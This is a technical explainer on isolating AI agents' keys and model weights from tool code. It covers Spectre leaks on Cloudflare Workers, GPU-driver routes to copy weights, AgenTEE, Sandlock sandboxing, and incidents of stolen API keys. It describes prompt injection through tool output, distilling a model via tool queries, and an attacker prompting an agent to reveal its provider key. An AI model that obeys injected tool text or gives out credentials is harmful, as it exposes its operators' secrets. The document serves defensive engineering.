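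Data that the processor read on the wrong path may still be in its cache, a small, fast memory, and later reads of cached data take less time. In a Spectre attack, the attacker's code causes a wrong prediction that makes the processor briefly read a secret it should not, and the secret's value affects what ends up in the cache. The attacker then times later reads to infer the secret one bit at a time. A check in the program's code cannot catch the read, because the program never officially reads the secret.

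Cloudflare's first defence was to stop scripts from measuring time precisely. A Worker's clock stops during computation and advances only with input or output, and a script can't start a second thread to use as a timer. A script can still get the time from another computer, but network delays make the answer imprecise, so the attacker has to repeat each measurement many times. Cloudflare reasoned that an attack would then take hours or weeks, which would give it time to detect the attack.

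The evidence at first supported this. *Dynamic Process Isolation* (2021) tested the idea on Workers and reports a leak of only 120 bits an hour. According to Cloudflare, even that was in an ideal scenario, with the "remote" clock on the same machine. The paper also introduces a defence of the same name, which monitors the processor's performance counters for each script and moves suspicious scripts into their own processes. A later version of the paper, *Robust and Scalable Process Isolation against Spectre in the Cloud*, reports a false-positive rate of 0.61%, which means few honest customers' scripts would incur the overhead of a separate process.

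### A token leaked in production

*Remote-Timer-as-a-Service* (Schwarzl, Xiao and colleagues, August 2026) showed that the attack could be 360 times faster. The research dates to 2024 and early 2025, before the protection keys, according to *A revisit of remote Spectre attacks on Cloudflare Workers* by Schwarzl and Pedersen, who both work at Cloudflare.

The researchers placed a token, a short credential that a web service accepts as proof of identity, in one of their own Workers. A second Worker of theirs, running in the same process, read the token from the first Worker's memory at up to 12 bits a second, with accuracy above 99%. Both Workers ran on Cloudflare's production system with the defences of the time switched on.

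These are best-case figures. The researchers fixed both Workers to one machine and ran the tests at night, when its processors were 10% to 25% busy. The exact accuracy, 99.16%, comes from a related test in which they read 128 bytes of known content at an address Cloudflare gave them through an internal tool. They report similar speed and accuracy for the token test. Heavier load slowed the attack and made its preparation fail more often, but the attack remained feasible.

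Detection failed for two reasons. Cloudflare moved a suspicious script to its own process only after the script had finished, and the researchers could keep one running for 5 to more than 20 hours. The detector also measured suspicious events relative to other processor activity, and the attack's constant network traffic increased that activity until the ratio looked normal.

Cloudflare still says in its documentation that it has not been able to develop a remote timing attack that works in production. It also describes using separate copies of the runtime, called cordons, to keep free customers out of the processes of large paying ones. Schwarzl and colleagues, however, report a single runtime process per machine. Both of Cloudflare's statements now need correcting or explaining. Schwarzl and Pedersen found no sign that anyone had used the attack against customers in the past three years.

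### What 12 bits a second amounts to

At this speed, the size of a secret largely determines whether an attacker can steal it:

| Secret | Size | At 12 bits a second | At 120 bits an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signing key | 256 bits | About 21 seconds | About 2 hours |
| API key of 40 characters | 320 bits | About 27 seconds | About 2 hours 40 minutes |
| Model weights | 16 GiB | About 363 years | About 131,000 years |

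The times don't include locating the data or correcting errors. The attacker must first follow a chain of pointers from the script's own memory to the victim's, and leaking each 64-bit pointer takes more than 5 seconds. At 99.16% accuracy, about two bits of a 256-bit key would be wrong, so the attacker would have to read it more than once. Rereading might turn 21 seconds into a minute or two, which makes little difference to the victim.

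The calculation for the weights is only illustrative, because 16 GiB would not fit in an isolate. Cloudflare also restarts its machines daily, which moves everything in memory. The attack could leak about 130 kilobytes in 24 hours before it had to find its target again. Daily restarts therefore help protect large data but do almost nothing to protect a key.

This rate doesn't limit the attack on other systems. A native library in an agent's own process can use the processor's precise clock instead of a remote one. The attack matters once a system such as ERIM or RLBox blocks direct reads.

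### Cloudflare's countermeasures

Cloudflare made three changes. The V8 sandbox removes the full 64-bit pointer that the attack relied on, and Schwarzl and colleagues confirmed in a local test that their method no longer works with the sandbox on. However, some kinds of object do not yet use the sandbox's offsets, and other variants of Spectre may exist.

The second change, the protection keys, blocks the direct read from one isolate's heap to another's. Schwarzl and colleagues consider such hardware protection the most effective defence for a shared process, but Schwarzl and Pedersen call the keys "not a complete answer" to Spectre, because there are few of them and the runtime has to manage them carefully. If someone found another way to read arbitrary addresses speculatively, isolates that share the attacker's key would still be exposed. A blocked speculative read would probably not raise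 the alarm either, because the processor discards the error along with the wrong prediction.

The protection that protection keys offer also depends on the processor. *A Systematic Evaluation of Transient Execution Attacks and Defenses* (2018) describes an attack on Intel's Skylake server processors in which speculative reads ignored protection keys. Intel fixed this in later chips. Cloudflare's servers in the 2026 study had AMD Zen 2 and Zen 3 processors. According to *Unlimited Lives* (2022), AMD has supported protection keys only since Zen 3, so any Zen 2 machines still in service would be unable to use them.

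Third, Cloudflare changed the detector to take account of scripts that run for a long time or use the network heavily. The company is also investigating whether it can recognise scripts that repeatedly request the time around intensive computation. It can't forbid such requests, because customers' code needs to communicate with other computers.

Schwarzl and colleagues also discuss LeakLess, a design in which a separate process or machine holds the secrets and inserts them into outgoing requests. For the invoice agent, this would be safer than letting the parent Worker add the API key, because the parent's copy is in the same address space as the parser. However, the developer has to mark every secret by hand, and the researchers doubt that the design would suit everyone who uses Cloudflare, because customers' requests may contain sensitive data that the code must process. An agent's signing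 key doesn't raise this problem, since the host needs only the signature.

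## AgenTEE: separating model weights from agent and tool code

Model weights are harder to hide from tool code than a signing key. The invoice host uses its 32-byte key for microseconds at a time and can keep it on one page. Its model weights fill 16 GiB and are in use whenever the model generates text. Copies of the weights also exist in a file on disk and in GPU memory, and closing a page of ordinary memory doesn't protect those copies. AgenTEE, a research system from April 2026, keeps the weights away from tools by running the model, the agent and each tool in separate virtual machines.

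### Closing 16 GiB during a tool call

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A typical model uses nearly all its weights for each token, so a 500-token answer takes about 500 passes over the 16 GiB of weights, which must stay readable throughout.

If the model runs on the CPU with its 16 GiB of weights in ordinary memory, the weights fill 4,194,304 pages of 4 KiB. A single `mprotect` call can cover all of these pages if they are contiguous, but the kernel still has to change every page-table entry. At 8 bytes each, the entries occupy 32 MiB. If the host uses 2 MiB pages instead, there are 8,192 entries, which occupy 64 KiB.

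Protection keys avoid repeated changes to the page-table entries. The host gives all the pages the same protection key when it loads the model, which changes each entry once. After that, a thread can allow or block access to all 16 GiB with one write to its PKRU register.

If the host handles one invoice at a time, it can block access to the weights during each tool call, because the model can't continue until the parser returns the extracted text. But a busy host works on several invoices at once, so the model is often generating text for one while the parser reads another. Page permissions apply to the whole process, so blocking access with `mprotect` would crash the model's threads unless the host paused them during every call. At ten PDFs a second and 20 milliseconds each, the model would be idle 20% of the time.

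Protection keys can let the model's threads access the weights while blocking the parser's thread. This still requires call gates and a monitor for system calls, because a hijacked parser could otherwise give itself access.

The parser may not need to read the pages if it can open the weights file. Some inference programs map this file into memory, so it has to stay on disk while the model runs. The host must therefore also drop its permission to open the file once it has loaded the weights.

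### What the GPU driver will copy

Many agent hosts run the model on a GPU, with a working copy of the weights in the GPU's own memory. NVIDIA's *Unified and System Memory* explains that a process has one range of virtual addresses for ordinary memory and the memory of all its GPUs. However, the CPU can't directly read GPU memory that the host allocated with `cudaMalloc`, a standard function in NVIDIA's CUDA software. CPU page permissions therefore have nothing to restrict. The parser can't read a weight with an ordinary instruction, but it can have the GPU driver copy the weights in three steps:

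1. It searches the host's ordinary memory for the address of the weights, which the inference library has to keep somewhere. According to NVIDIA's *Interprocess Communication*, any thread in a process can use a GPU address that another thread created.
2. It calls `cuMemGetAddressRange`, which NVIDIA's *Memory Management* lists among the driver's functions, to find where the allocation starts and how large it is.
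3. It calls `cuMemcpy` to copy the allocation to ordinary memory. NVIDIA's *Unified Addressing* confirms that this function copies between any two addresses, whether they belong to the CPU or the GPU.

Copying 16 GiB of weights between the GPU and CPU takes about 0.7 seconds at 25 GB a second, a plausible speed for that link. Sending them over a gigabit network takes more than two minutes, so a limit on outgoing traffic protects weights much better than it protects a key.

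On AMD GPUs, the parser may not need the driver's copy function. AMD's *GPU memory*, from an older version of its documentation, lists memory allocated with the equivalent function, `hipMalloc`, as directly accessible to the CPU.

A GPU context, which holds a program's allocations and other state on the GPU, doesn't separate the parser from the model either. By default, all code in a process that uses CUDA's runtime functions shares one context per GPU. NVIDIA's *Difference between the driver and runtime APIs* warns that a plug-in that resets the GPU destroys the shared context, which makes the other plug-ins fail. A plug-in can create its own context to avoid such accidents, but malicious code can switch back to the model's context.

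The GPU may also weaken the protection of ordinary memory. On systems with full support for unified memory, code on the GPU can access any memory the host process owns, according to NVIDIA's *Unified Memory*. PKRU is a CPU register, so it probably doesn't restrict these reads. A parser that could run code on the GPU might then read a signing key in memory guarded by a protection key. A system such as ERIM would have to block the parser's requests to the GPU driver as well as its other system calls.

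The host can avoid most of these problems by running the model in a separate process, under the only user account that can open the weights file. A GPU address from one process isn't valid in another unless the owner shares the memory through a handle. If the host does share GPU memory with a tool, it may expose other data too, because `cudaMalloc` may put several allocations in one larger block and the handle gives access to the whole block. NVIDIA recommends sharing only allocations whose size is a multiple of 2 MiB.

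### A virtual machine for each component

A separate process still leaves the weights open to the operating system and anyone who controls it. This matters to a company whose model runs on other people's phones or computers. Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2026), in *AgenTEE*, designed a system for such devices, where the model, the agent and the tools may come from companies that don't trust one another. It protects three groups of assets:

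- The model's owner wants to protect the weights and the key-value cache, which holds intermediate results from the text processed so far. An attacker who read the cache might be able to reconstruct the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. An attacker who could write to either might change how the model behaves.
- The agent's developer wants to protect the agent's code and the system prompt.
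- Each third-party application has its own API keys, database credentials and private program logic.

AgenTEE puts the inference engine, the agent and each third-party application in separate confidential virtual machines. An ordinary virtual machine has its own operating system, but the hypervisor that runs it can read its memory. With a confidential virtual machine, the hardware prevents the hypervisor and the device's main operating system from reading that memory.

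AgenTEE uses Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA), an extension of the Armv9-A processor design, to run protected virtual machines called realms. The hypervisor allocates memory and processor time to each realm, but trusted firmware called the Realm Management Monitor (RMM) carries out or rejects the hypervisor's requests, so the hypervisor can't map a realm's memory for itself. A realm can run a whole existing program without changes, whereas CCAegis uses the same hardware to protect selected functions in one program.

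In AgenTEE, the components start as follows:

1. The device starts each realm from a publicly available image that contains no secrets.
2. The realm opens an encrypted connection to its owner and sends an attestation token. This is a statement, signed by the RMM, that identifies the software in the realm.
3. The owner checks the token and sends the secret assets, such as the weights or the agent's code, over the same connection.
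4. The realms check one another's identity and set up areas of shared memory.
5. The agent's realm signals that it is ready. An ordinary application on the device then passes the user's requests to it.

The weights arrive over an encrypted connection and go straight into the realm's memory, so the device's main operating system never receives a readable file.

The shared memory comes from CAEC, earlier work by some of the same researchers. Only realms that have checked one another can use a shared area, and the hypervisor can't read it. Abdollahi and colleagues added a 184-line Python module that divides each area into message channels, so the realms can exchange prompts and answers without encrypting each message.

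If the invoice agent ran on AgenTEE, the PDF parser would have its own realm. An attacker who hijacked the parser could read the current document, any credentials the parser needs and its shared channels. The parser's page table wouldn't map the weights or the signing key, and its system calls would go to its own realm's kernel. The attacks that use the kernel to get around ERIM would therefore reach only the parser's own memory. But a plugin the developer loaded into the agent's process would have the same access as before.

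Everyone has to trust the processor and its firmware. Abdollahi and colleagues report that the RMM has about 27,000 lines of code and that the hypervisor, which the owners don't have to trust, has about 300,000. The 27,000 lines don't include all the trusted code. AgenTEE modifies the RMM to support shared memory, and each owner also has to trust the operating system inside its own realm, which is Linux in the prototype. The design assumes that users trust their own device with what they type, and it doesn't cover physical attacks or side channels.

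### The prototype and its overhead

No processor with CCA was on sale in April 2026, so the researchers used OpenCCA, which imitates the architecture on existing hardware, on a small Radxa Rock 5B board. They warn that OpenCCA can't be used to predict exactly how fast future CCA processors will be.

They wrote two agents, a chatbot and a travel planner that produces schedules and cost estimates. Each ran with two small models, a 437 MB version of GPT-2 Medium and a 773 MB version of Llama 3.2 1B. They compared AgenTEE with two less protected arrangements, in which the agent and the model ran as ordinary processes or in ordinary virtual machines. The table gives the median time for nine queries, in seconds:

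| Agent and model | Processes | Virtual machines | AgenTEE | AgenTEE's overhead compared with processes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, GPT-2 | 93.45 | 96.29 | 98.25 | 5.14% |
| Chatbot, Llama | 277.80 | 284.90 | 289.55 | 4.23% |
| Planner, GPT-2 | 163.82 | 168.99 | 170.77 | 4.24% |
| Planner, Llama | 462.31 | 473.26 | 485.18 | 4.95% |

The paper gives the last overhead as 4.08%, but its reported times give 4.95%. Both figures fit its claim of less than 5.15%. That claim covers the whole query, and the model's running time alone rose by 6.57% for the chatbot with GPT-2. In three of the four rows, more than half of the overhead comes from using virtual machines at all. Making them confidential added between 1.05% and 2.52%.

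These figures don't show how much AgenTEE would slow down a real agent. The model ran entirely on the CPU, and queries took between a minute and a half and eight minutes, so almost any delay in passing messages would be small by comparison. On a GPU that answered in two seconds, a fixed delay of 100 milliseconds would add 5%. Abdollahi and colleagues expect a future extension of CCA to let realms use GPUs securely. They timed only the exchange between agent and model, with no third-party application involved, so the delay from calling a parser in its own realm is unknown.

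### Questions and answers still cross the boundary

A tool in its own realm can't copy the weights, but it can still influence what the model reads and may see what the model writes. The invoice parser could return instructions for the model to send its system prompt to another tool. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026), a survey of confidential computing for AI agents, stresses that protected memory doesn't stop an agent from leaking data through its own outputs or tool calls. Attestation doesn't prevent this either. It shows which parser is running, and a parser written to steal data will pass the check if the owner approved that version.

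Some tools can also query the model. Forough and colleagues describe an analysis of sampling, a Model Context Protocol feature that lets a tool server send messages to the model. The analysis found that the host couldn't distinguish these messages from the user's own. A malicious tool with this access could collect many answers and use them to train another model to imitate the first. The imitation wouldn't contain the original weights, but it might reproduce some of the abilities that made them valuable.

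The agent can make the model harder to copy through its answers by limiting how often each tool may query it and by returning only text, since token probabilities reveal more about the weights. The agent's code has to enforce these limits because the processor can't distinguish ordinary queries from ones meant to copy the model.

Side channels threaten the weights less than they threaten keys, because leaking 16 GiB at the rates measured on Cloudflare Workers would take centuries. Mistakes in dividing the model between protected and unprotected hardware can expose the weights much faster. Some systems save time by keeping only part of a model in protected memory and disguising the rest before an unprotected GPU processes it. Forough and colleagues cite a 2026 attack on designs that reuse precomputed secrets for the disguise, which recovered weights from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model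 in about six minutes.

### Confidential virtual machines in use today

Companies can already run confidential virtual machines on servers with Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP. Forough and colleagues consider both more mature than Arm CCA, which researchers have mostly used in prototypes. They also cite a 2025 survey of more than 600 IT leaders by the market research company IDC, in which 18% of organisations had confidential computing in production and 57% were testing it. The survey covered all uses of confidential computing, so it doesn't show how many companies use it to protect agents.

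For a large model, the protection must also cover the GPU. NVIDIA's H100 can keep weights in a protected region of its memory, and the system encrypts data sent there from the CPU. TDX or SEV-SNP must still protect the CPU side. The survey reports measured throughput losses of 4% to 8%, compared with a 22% overhead for a model on a device with Arm CCA. The 22% comes from a different experiment than AgenTEE's, which is another reason to treat AgenTEE's 5% with caution.

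The closest equivalent to AgenTEE on server hardware is Omega, a research system that combines SEV-SNP with the H100. It runs agents in separate protected units and checks each tool call against a written policy before allowing it. Its virtual machines can't share memory as AgenTEE's do, because SEV-SNP encrypts each one's memory with a different key, so messages between them need their own encryption. In CAEC's tests, encrypted messages took up to 209 times as many processor cycles as shared memory.

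Forough and colleagues found no established system that protects a production agent from end to end. They also point out that TDX offers little separation between the parts of a program inside one virtual machine. Moving the whole invoice host into one TDX virtual machine would protect the weights from the cloud provider but not from the PDF parser, which would still need its own process or virtual machine.

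## Sandlock: running tool code in a confined process

Running the PDF parser in a separate process requires no special processor or modified kernel, and it works even if the parser is available only as a binary. The host starts the parser as a child process, writes the PDF's bytes to one pipe and reads the extracted text from another. Because the parser has its own page table, it can't use `mprotect` or WRPKRU to open the host's memory. If a malformed PDF crashes the parser, the host keeps running.

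### What the child inherits

An unrestricted child can still obtain both keys, because it inherits the host's environment and can open the key file under the same user account. It also inherits any open file that the host hasn't marked close-on-exec, and it can send whatever it reads over the network.

Local MCP servers that communicate over standard input and output are the usual example. Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* warns that this "stdio transport is not a sandbox" and leaves isolation to whoever deploys the server. Attackers target credentials stored in files. Li and colleagues cite a July 2026 campaign against users of agent skills that reached more than 1.7 million installations and collected SSH keys, cloud credentials and package-manager tokens. To stop such theft, the host has to limit the child process's access to files, environment variables and the network.

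### Fixed rules and a supervisor

The May 2026 paper *Sandlock*, by Cong Wang and Yusheng Zheng, describes an open-source Linux tool that sets these limits without administrator rights, a container or a virtual machine. The tool uses two kernel features for rules that the host can fix in advance. Landlock restricts which files a process can use and which TCP ports it can connect to, and seccomp filters its system calls. A process can't remove either restriction once applied, and its child processes inherit both.

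A copy of Sandlock's README on the software index Ecosyste.ms gives the order of the steps:

1. The host forks. The child is still running Sandlock's own code, and it gives up the ability to gain extra privileges from programs it runs later.
2. The child applies the Landlock rules and then the seccomp filter.
3. It waits until a supervisor in the parent process is ready.
4. It closes all inherited files except standard input, output and error.
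5. It loads the parser, which replaces the memory copied from the host.

The parser's first instruction therefore runs with every restriction in place, so this works against a parser that is malicious from the start.

Some decisions depend on values that the host can't know in advance. For example, a tool might be allowed to contact only one web service. When the tool calls `connect`, the destination address is in its memory, where a seccomp filter can't read it, so seccomp pauses the call and notifies the supervisor. The supervisor copies the address, checks the copy against the list of permitted destinations, and makes the connection itself on a duplicate of the tool's socket. As with the Endokernel, another thread can't change the copied address after the check.

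The supervisor looks up each permitted host name once, at the start, so an attacker can't later redirect the name to another address. It can also pass web requests through a local proxy that checks the method, host and path. The proxy can check encrypted requests only if the tool trusts a certificate that the operator creates for the proxy. Otherwise, Sandlock can restrict only their destination, and an attacker with an account at a permitted service could receive stolen data there.

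The host can tighten the rules while a tool runs. For example, an installation script may need the network to download packages, while the tests that follow do not. The host can supply a function that detects when the tests start and removes network access from then on. Wang and Zheng warn against using this function to block programs by name, since hostile code can rename them.

### A policy for the invoice parser

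The invoice parser needs very little access. If the host sends each PDF through standard input, the parser doesn't even need access to the folder of invoices.

| Resource | What the parser may use | If the operator sets nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Files | Read its own program and the system libraries; write nothing | No access |
| Network | Nothing | No outgoing connections |
| Environment | A minimal set of variables | A copy of the host's environment |
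| Open files | Standard input, output and error | The same |
| GPU | Nothing | Nothing |
| Processes | At most four | Sandlock's own limit |
| Memory | 512 MB | No limit |
| Time | 30 seconds for each PDF | No limit |

As a command, this is roughly:

`sandlock run --clean-env -r /usr -r /lib -r /lib64 -m 512M -P 4 -t 30 -- pdf-parser`

`--clean-env` is the most important option for protecting the API key. According to Multikernel's *sandlock Go SDK* (2026), the documentation for using Sandlock from Go programs, a clean environment is optional. An operator who restricts files and the network but forgets this option gives the parser the key. The parser can't send the key anywhere directly, but it can include the key in the extracted text, which goes to the model.

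Many of the README's sample commands also let the program read all of `/etc`. Server software often keeps passwords in configuration files there, so an operator who copies these commands should replace `/etc` with only the files the parser needs.

Under this policy, a hijacked parser can access only one PDF and a pipe back to the host. It can still return a false account number or instructions for the model, so the host has to treat the text it returns as untrusted.

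### Separate rights for each stage

Prompt injection is most dangerous when the same component can read private data, receive untrusted content and communicate with the outside. Sandlock lets a developer split a task that needs all three into stages that each have their own rights and are connected by pipes.

For instance, the invoice agent could parse the PDF in a first stage without network access, then upload the extracted text to an accounting service in a second. The second stage could connect only to that service and would have no access to the invoices or the signing key. An attacker who hijacked the parser could not contact another server, and one who hijacked the uploader could not read other invoices from disk.

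Sandlock restricts what each stage can do but not what it writes to the pipe, so the parser could still pass false data to the uploader. The developer must also choose a sensible division, because Sandlock will enforce a bad one just as strictly.

### The measured cost

Wang and Zheng tested Sandlock on a six-core AMD Ryzen computer running Linux 6.18. They ran `/bin/echo`, which does almost nothing, 20 times and took the median. Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to the start-up time. Docker took roughly 300 milliseconds from start to finish, about 44 times as long as Sandlock.

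They then measured a program that keeps running. Fifty simulated clients sent 100,000 requests to Redis, an in-memory database, and the researchers repeated the test five times. Median throughput with Sandlock was within 0.5% of the figure without it, while the time within which 99% of requests finished was about 4% longer:

| | Without a sandbox | Sandlock |
|---|---|---|
| Writes per second | 75,500 | 75,200 |
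| Reads per second | 73,900 | 74,200 |
| Time within which 99% of requests finished | 0.49 ms | 0.51 ms |

The difference in throughput is smaller than the variation between runs. An earlier test in the README measured Redis at 97.1% of its normal speed. Redis is a favourable case because it ran under fixed rules that the kernel enforces without involving the supervisor. When the supervisor had to handle every network message, a short exchange between two sandboxed programs took 55 microseconds instead of 20. That delay hardly matters to an agent waiting for a model, since a model call takes between 100 milliseconds and 10 seconds.

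The researchers also ran ten checks of the restrictions, such as trying to read a forbidden file, connect to a forbidden host or exceed the memory limit. Sandlock behaved correctly in all ten. These checks show that the rules work as documented, but none was an attempt to break out of the sandbox.

### When in-process speed still matters

At one tool call per second, 5 milliseconds is 0.5% of the time. A host that previously called the parser as a library must also add the time to start a process, which was 2 milliseconds for `/bin/echo` in the README's test, bringing the total to 0.7%. A parser written in Python would take longer because the interpreter also has to start.

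The host can avoid most of this by starting the parser once and sending it one PDF after another. The table compares the two approaches with ERIM. It uses Narayan and colleagues' figure of 7.4 microseconds for a call to a process that sleeps between calls, and 260 cycles, or 0.1 microseconds, for ERIM's slowest switch. The measurements come from different computers, so only the large differences are meaningful.

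| Calls per second | New Sandlock process for each call | Process that keeps running | ERIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.0007% | 0.00001% |
| 10 | 5% | 0.007% | 0.0001% |
| 10,000 | Impossible: 50 seconds of start-up every second | 7.4% | 0.1% |

Starting a new process for each PDF is safer than reusing one, because an attacker who hijacks the parser loses control when it exits. If the parser keeps running, the attacker can read and alter every later invoice. For programs that are slow to start, Sandlock can prepare one process and fork a confined copy for each task, which takes about 0.53 milliseconds per copy. The prepared process must not contain any secrets, since every copy would receive them.

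In-process isolation is still worthwhile for code that the host calls thousands or millions of times a second. When ERIM protected NGINX's session keys, the server switched between trusted and untrusted code about 1.2 million times a second, far too often for messages between processes. A library that works directly on the host's large data structures is also hard to move to another process, because the host would have to copy the data or redesign how the two share it. An invoice parser has neither problem, since it needs only one message in and one message out. The delay from starting its process will usually be much shorter than the model's response time.

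### One kernel for both processes

The parser and the host still use the same kernel. If a permitted system call has an exploitable bug, a hijacked parser may be able to take over the kernel and read both keys from the host's memory. Seccomp reduces this risk by blocking some calls, but the parser needs others to work. Wang and Zheng exclude kernel bugs and side channels from their threat model, and recommend a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own kernel, for services that run hostile code from many customers. They give a start-up time of about 100 milliseconds for Firecracker, a common microVM system. At one call a second, starting a new microVM for each call would take up about 10% of the time.

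The supervisor must also be free of exploitable bugs, because it runs in the parent process and handles requests from the parser. Its memory limit counts the address space a program requests but misses some stack growth. The limit is adequate for a parser that uses too much memory by accident, but a determined attacker might get around it.

Sandlock normally requires Linux 6.12 or later. The version in the paper does not run on older kernels, but Multikernel's August 2026 documentation describes settings that skip protections the kernel lacks. Operators who use these settings should check which restrictions remain. NVIDIA's *Sandboxing Agents with AI Workbench* warns of a similar problem with containers, which may not provide the host system support needed by Cursor, a coding tool whose sandbox also uses Landlock and seccomp.

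Sandlock can also restrict the agent host. Once the host has loaded the model's weights and the signing key, it can permanently give up access to the files that contain them. A plugin in the same process could then no longer open those files, but it could still read the copies in memory.

A tool that needs an API key is harder to confine, because the key must be inside the sandbox unless a credential broker makes the tool's requests for it.

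### How many people use a sandbox

Prasakis (2026), in *SideKernel*, reports an informal online survey of people who use coding agents. Of 80 respondents, 68 used such agents:

| Use of a sandbox | Respondents | Share of the 68 |
|---|---|---|
| Use one now | 26 | 38.2% |
| Used one but stopped | 7 | 10.3% |
| Have never used one | 35 | 51.5% |

The survey is weak evidence about coding-agent users as a whole. Prasakis recruited respondents through his professional network, a start-up community in Zurich and online groups at Georgia Tech, and a third of the 68 worked in cybersecurity. He therefore expects actual use to be lower than 38.2%. He also designed the survey to guide development of his own sandbox, SideKernel, which runs coding agents in a microVM on Apple computers.

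The question may also have undercounted sandbox use. Seven of the 35 who said they had never used a sandbox also said that the one built into their coding agent was sufficient. If all seven had it switched on, the total would be 33 of 68, or 49%. Sandboxing by default is becoming more common. The code editor Zed, for example, now blocks its agent's terminal from making network requests and writing outside the project. But a sandbox that blocks only writes and network access leaves credential files readable, so these figures don't show how many users have protected their keys.

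Among the 35, 21 had never considered using a sandbox and nine thought the benefit wasn't worth the effort. Current and former users most often complained about setting up their tools again, getting network connections to work and sharing files. None of them specifically mentioned the overhead of individual tool calls, though four of the 33 said the sandbox was slow or slowed their computer.

Many developers rely on approving an agent's actions instead. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents, of whom 53% said they restricted the agent's access in some way. But 64% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, and 21% did so when the agent asked to read secrets or other sensitive files. Those who knew of a security incident or worrying practice involving agents were more likely to approve actions this way. A sandbox can enforce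 limits and also reduce the number of approval requests. Cursor reports that its sandboxed agents stop for approval 40% less often than unsandboxed ones, and that when they do stop, it is mostly because they need the internet.

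## Plug-ins that stole API keys, and credential brokers

A tool that calls a paid service normally needs an API key, and it can send that key to someone else. *Multiple JetBrains IDE plugins caught stealing AI keys* (Makari, 2026) reports at least 15 plugins that did this to users of JetBrains' code editors. Aikido, the security company where Makari works, found the plugins on the JetBrains Marketplace in June 2026.

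### Keys typed into a settings page

The plugins offered working chat, code review and unit test features based on DeepSeek and other models. To use them, the user pasted a provider's API key into the plugin's settings and clicked Apply. The plugin saved the key and immediately sent a copy to a fixed IP address over unencrypted HTTP. The code that Makari published sends only keys that begin with "sk-" and are 51 characters long. According to Techzine, the news site BleepingComputer independently examined one of the plugins and found the same function.

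Nobody knows how many keys the attackers obtained. The Marketplace counted 69,990 installs, but 53,298 were of two plugins that Makari lists as released on 9 and 10 June, days before the report. Makari warns that vendors can easily inflate install counts, and also found fake five-star reviews. The plugins also had a paid tier, in which the attackers' server supplied users with working API keys. Makari suspects that these keys were stolen from other users.

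After receiving reports on 16 June, JetBrains (2026) removed the plugins, banned the seven publisher accounts and remotely disabled installed copies, effective at the next restart. Its automated checker had missed the plugins because it tests compatibility and the use of programming interfaces, not where data goes. Legitimate AI plugins also read keys from their settings and make web requests. JetBrains is adding rules that flag fixed IP addresses and unencrypted connections, but an attacker could avoid both by using HTTPS and an ordinary domain name. It is also adding a code review for plugins that handle keys, which would be harder to avoid.

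ERIM, a separate process or a confidential virtual machine would not have prevented this theft, because the user gave the key to the plugin. Restricting network destinations would have prevented it. Sandlock, for example, could have allowed connections to the model provider and blocked the attackers' address. But the plugins ran inside the editor's process, and the editor needs to reach many hosts, so each plugin would first have needed its own process. JetBrains recommends tools that use the Agent Client Protocol, which exchange structured messages with the editor over standard input and output. Such a tool could still send a key anywhere unless the user also restricted its network access.

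JetBrains also found that the plugins replaced the TLS certificate check for the editor's whole Java process, which turned off warnings about untrusted certificates. Connections made by the editor and other plugins may therefore have lost this protection too.

### A key that an agent revealed

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, lost a key without installing any malicious tool. According to METR (2026), one of its researchers ran agents on a personal rented server in March 2026 and controlled them through a web dashboard. The dashboard was supposed to require a Google login, but a flaw in its AI-generated code silently disabled that requirement, so anyone on the internet could use the dashboard for several days.

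An attacker found the dashboard, probably by searching lists of newly registered websites for names related to AI, and prompted an agent to reveal its provider key. The attacker also added an SSH key to keep access to the server. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of model credits that the model's developer had given METR for free.

The agent could read its own key, so a memory boundary around its tools would have made no difference. If the agent had held only a placeholder, as commands do behind OpenClaw's egress proxy, it would have had no key to reveal. But with SSH access, the attacker could have searched the rest of the server, so the real key would have needed to be on another machine. OpenClaw's cloud workers are set up this way, with the gateway making their model requests.

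METR took so long to notice partly because its evaluations normally use large amounts of credit and produce many errors. At the time, it had no way to set a spending limit on this kind of key. A limit of $1,000 a day would have capped the loss over 21 days at $21,000, although it might have interrupted METR's own work. METR has since added spending alerts where it can, and now reviews the security of applications that researchers put online.

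### The LiteLLM package

LiteLLM is a Python library for calling models from many providers, so an agent host may load it into the same process as its API keys. On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions to PyPI, the public index of Python packages. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) traces the attack to LiteLLM's build system, which ran a security scanner called Trivy without pinning it to a specific version, in an environment that also contained the credentials for publishing releases. A compromised copy of Trivy could read those credentials from the environment variables.

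In LiteLLM 1.82.7, the malicious code was in the file for the gateway server and ran when a program imported that file. Version 1.82.8 also included a `.pth` file, which Python processes every time it starts. Willison (2026), in *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8*, points out that installing the package was therefore enough to trigger the code, even if no program imported it.

A mistake by the attackers exposed the second version. The `.pth` file started another Python process, which ran the file again, and so on until the machine crashed. This happened to an engineer at the company FutureSearch, where an MCP plugin in the code editor Cursor had brought in LiteLLM as an indirect dependency. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) describes what the code did:

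- It collected environment variables, `.env` files, SSH keys, database passwords and cloud credentials.
- It queried the cloud provider's metadata service, which can issue temporary credentials to a machine.
- It encrypted the results and sent them to `models.litellm.cloud`, a domain that didn't belong to LiteLLM.
- On Kubernetes, which manages containers across many machines, it tried to read all the cluster's secrets and install a backdoor on every machine.

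LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes, while PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, with more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's figure is probably more reliable, because PyPI runs the index and breaks the period into the time from upload to first report and the time from first report to quarantine. Automated build systems download the same package repeatedly, so the download count doesn't equal the number of victims.

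Guarded pages or protection keys would have left the files and environment variables exposed. Sandlock could have blocked both the collection and the upload, with a clean environment and short lists of permitted files and hosts. The operator would also have had to install the package inside the sandbox, because the `.pth` file affects every program that uses the same Python installation. But a host that calls models through LiteLLM has to give it the provider key, and inside a sandbox only the list of permitted hosts would have protected that key.

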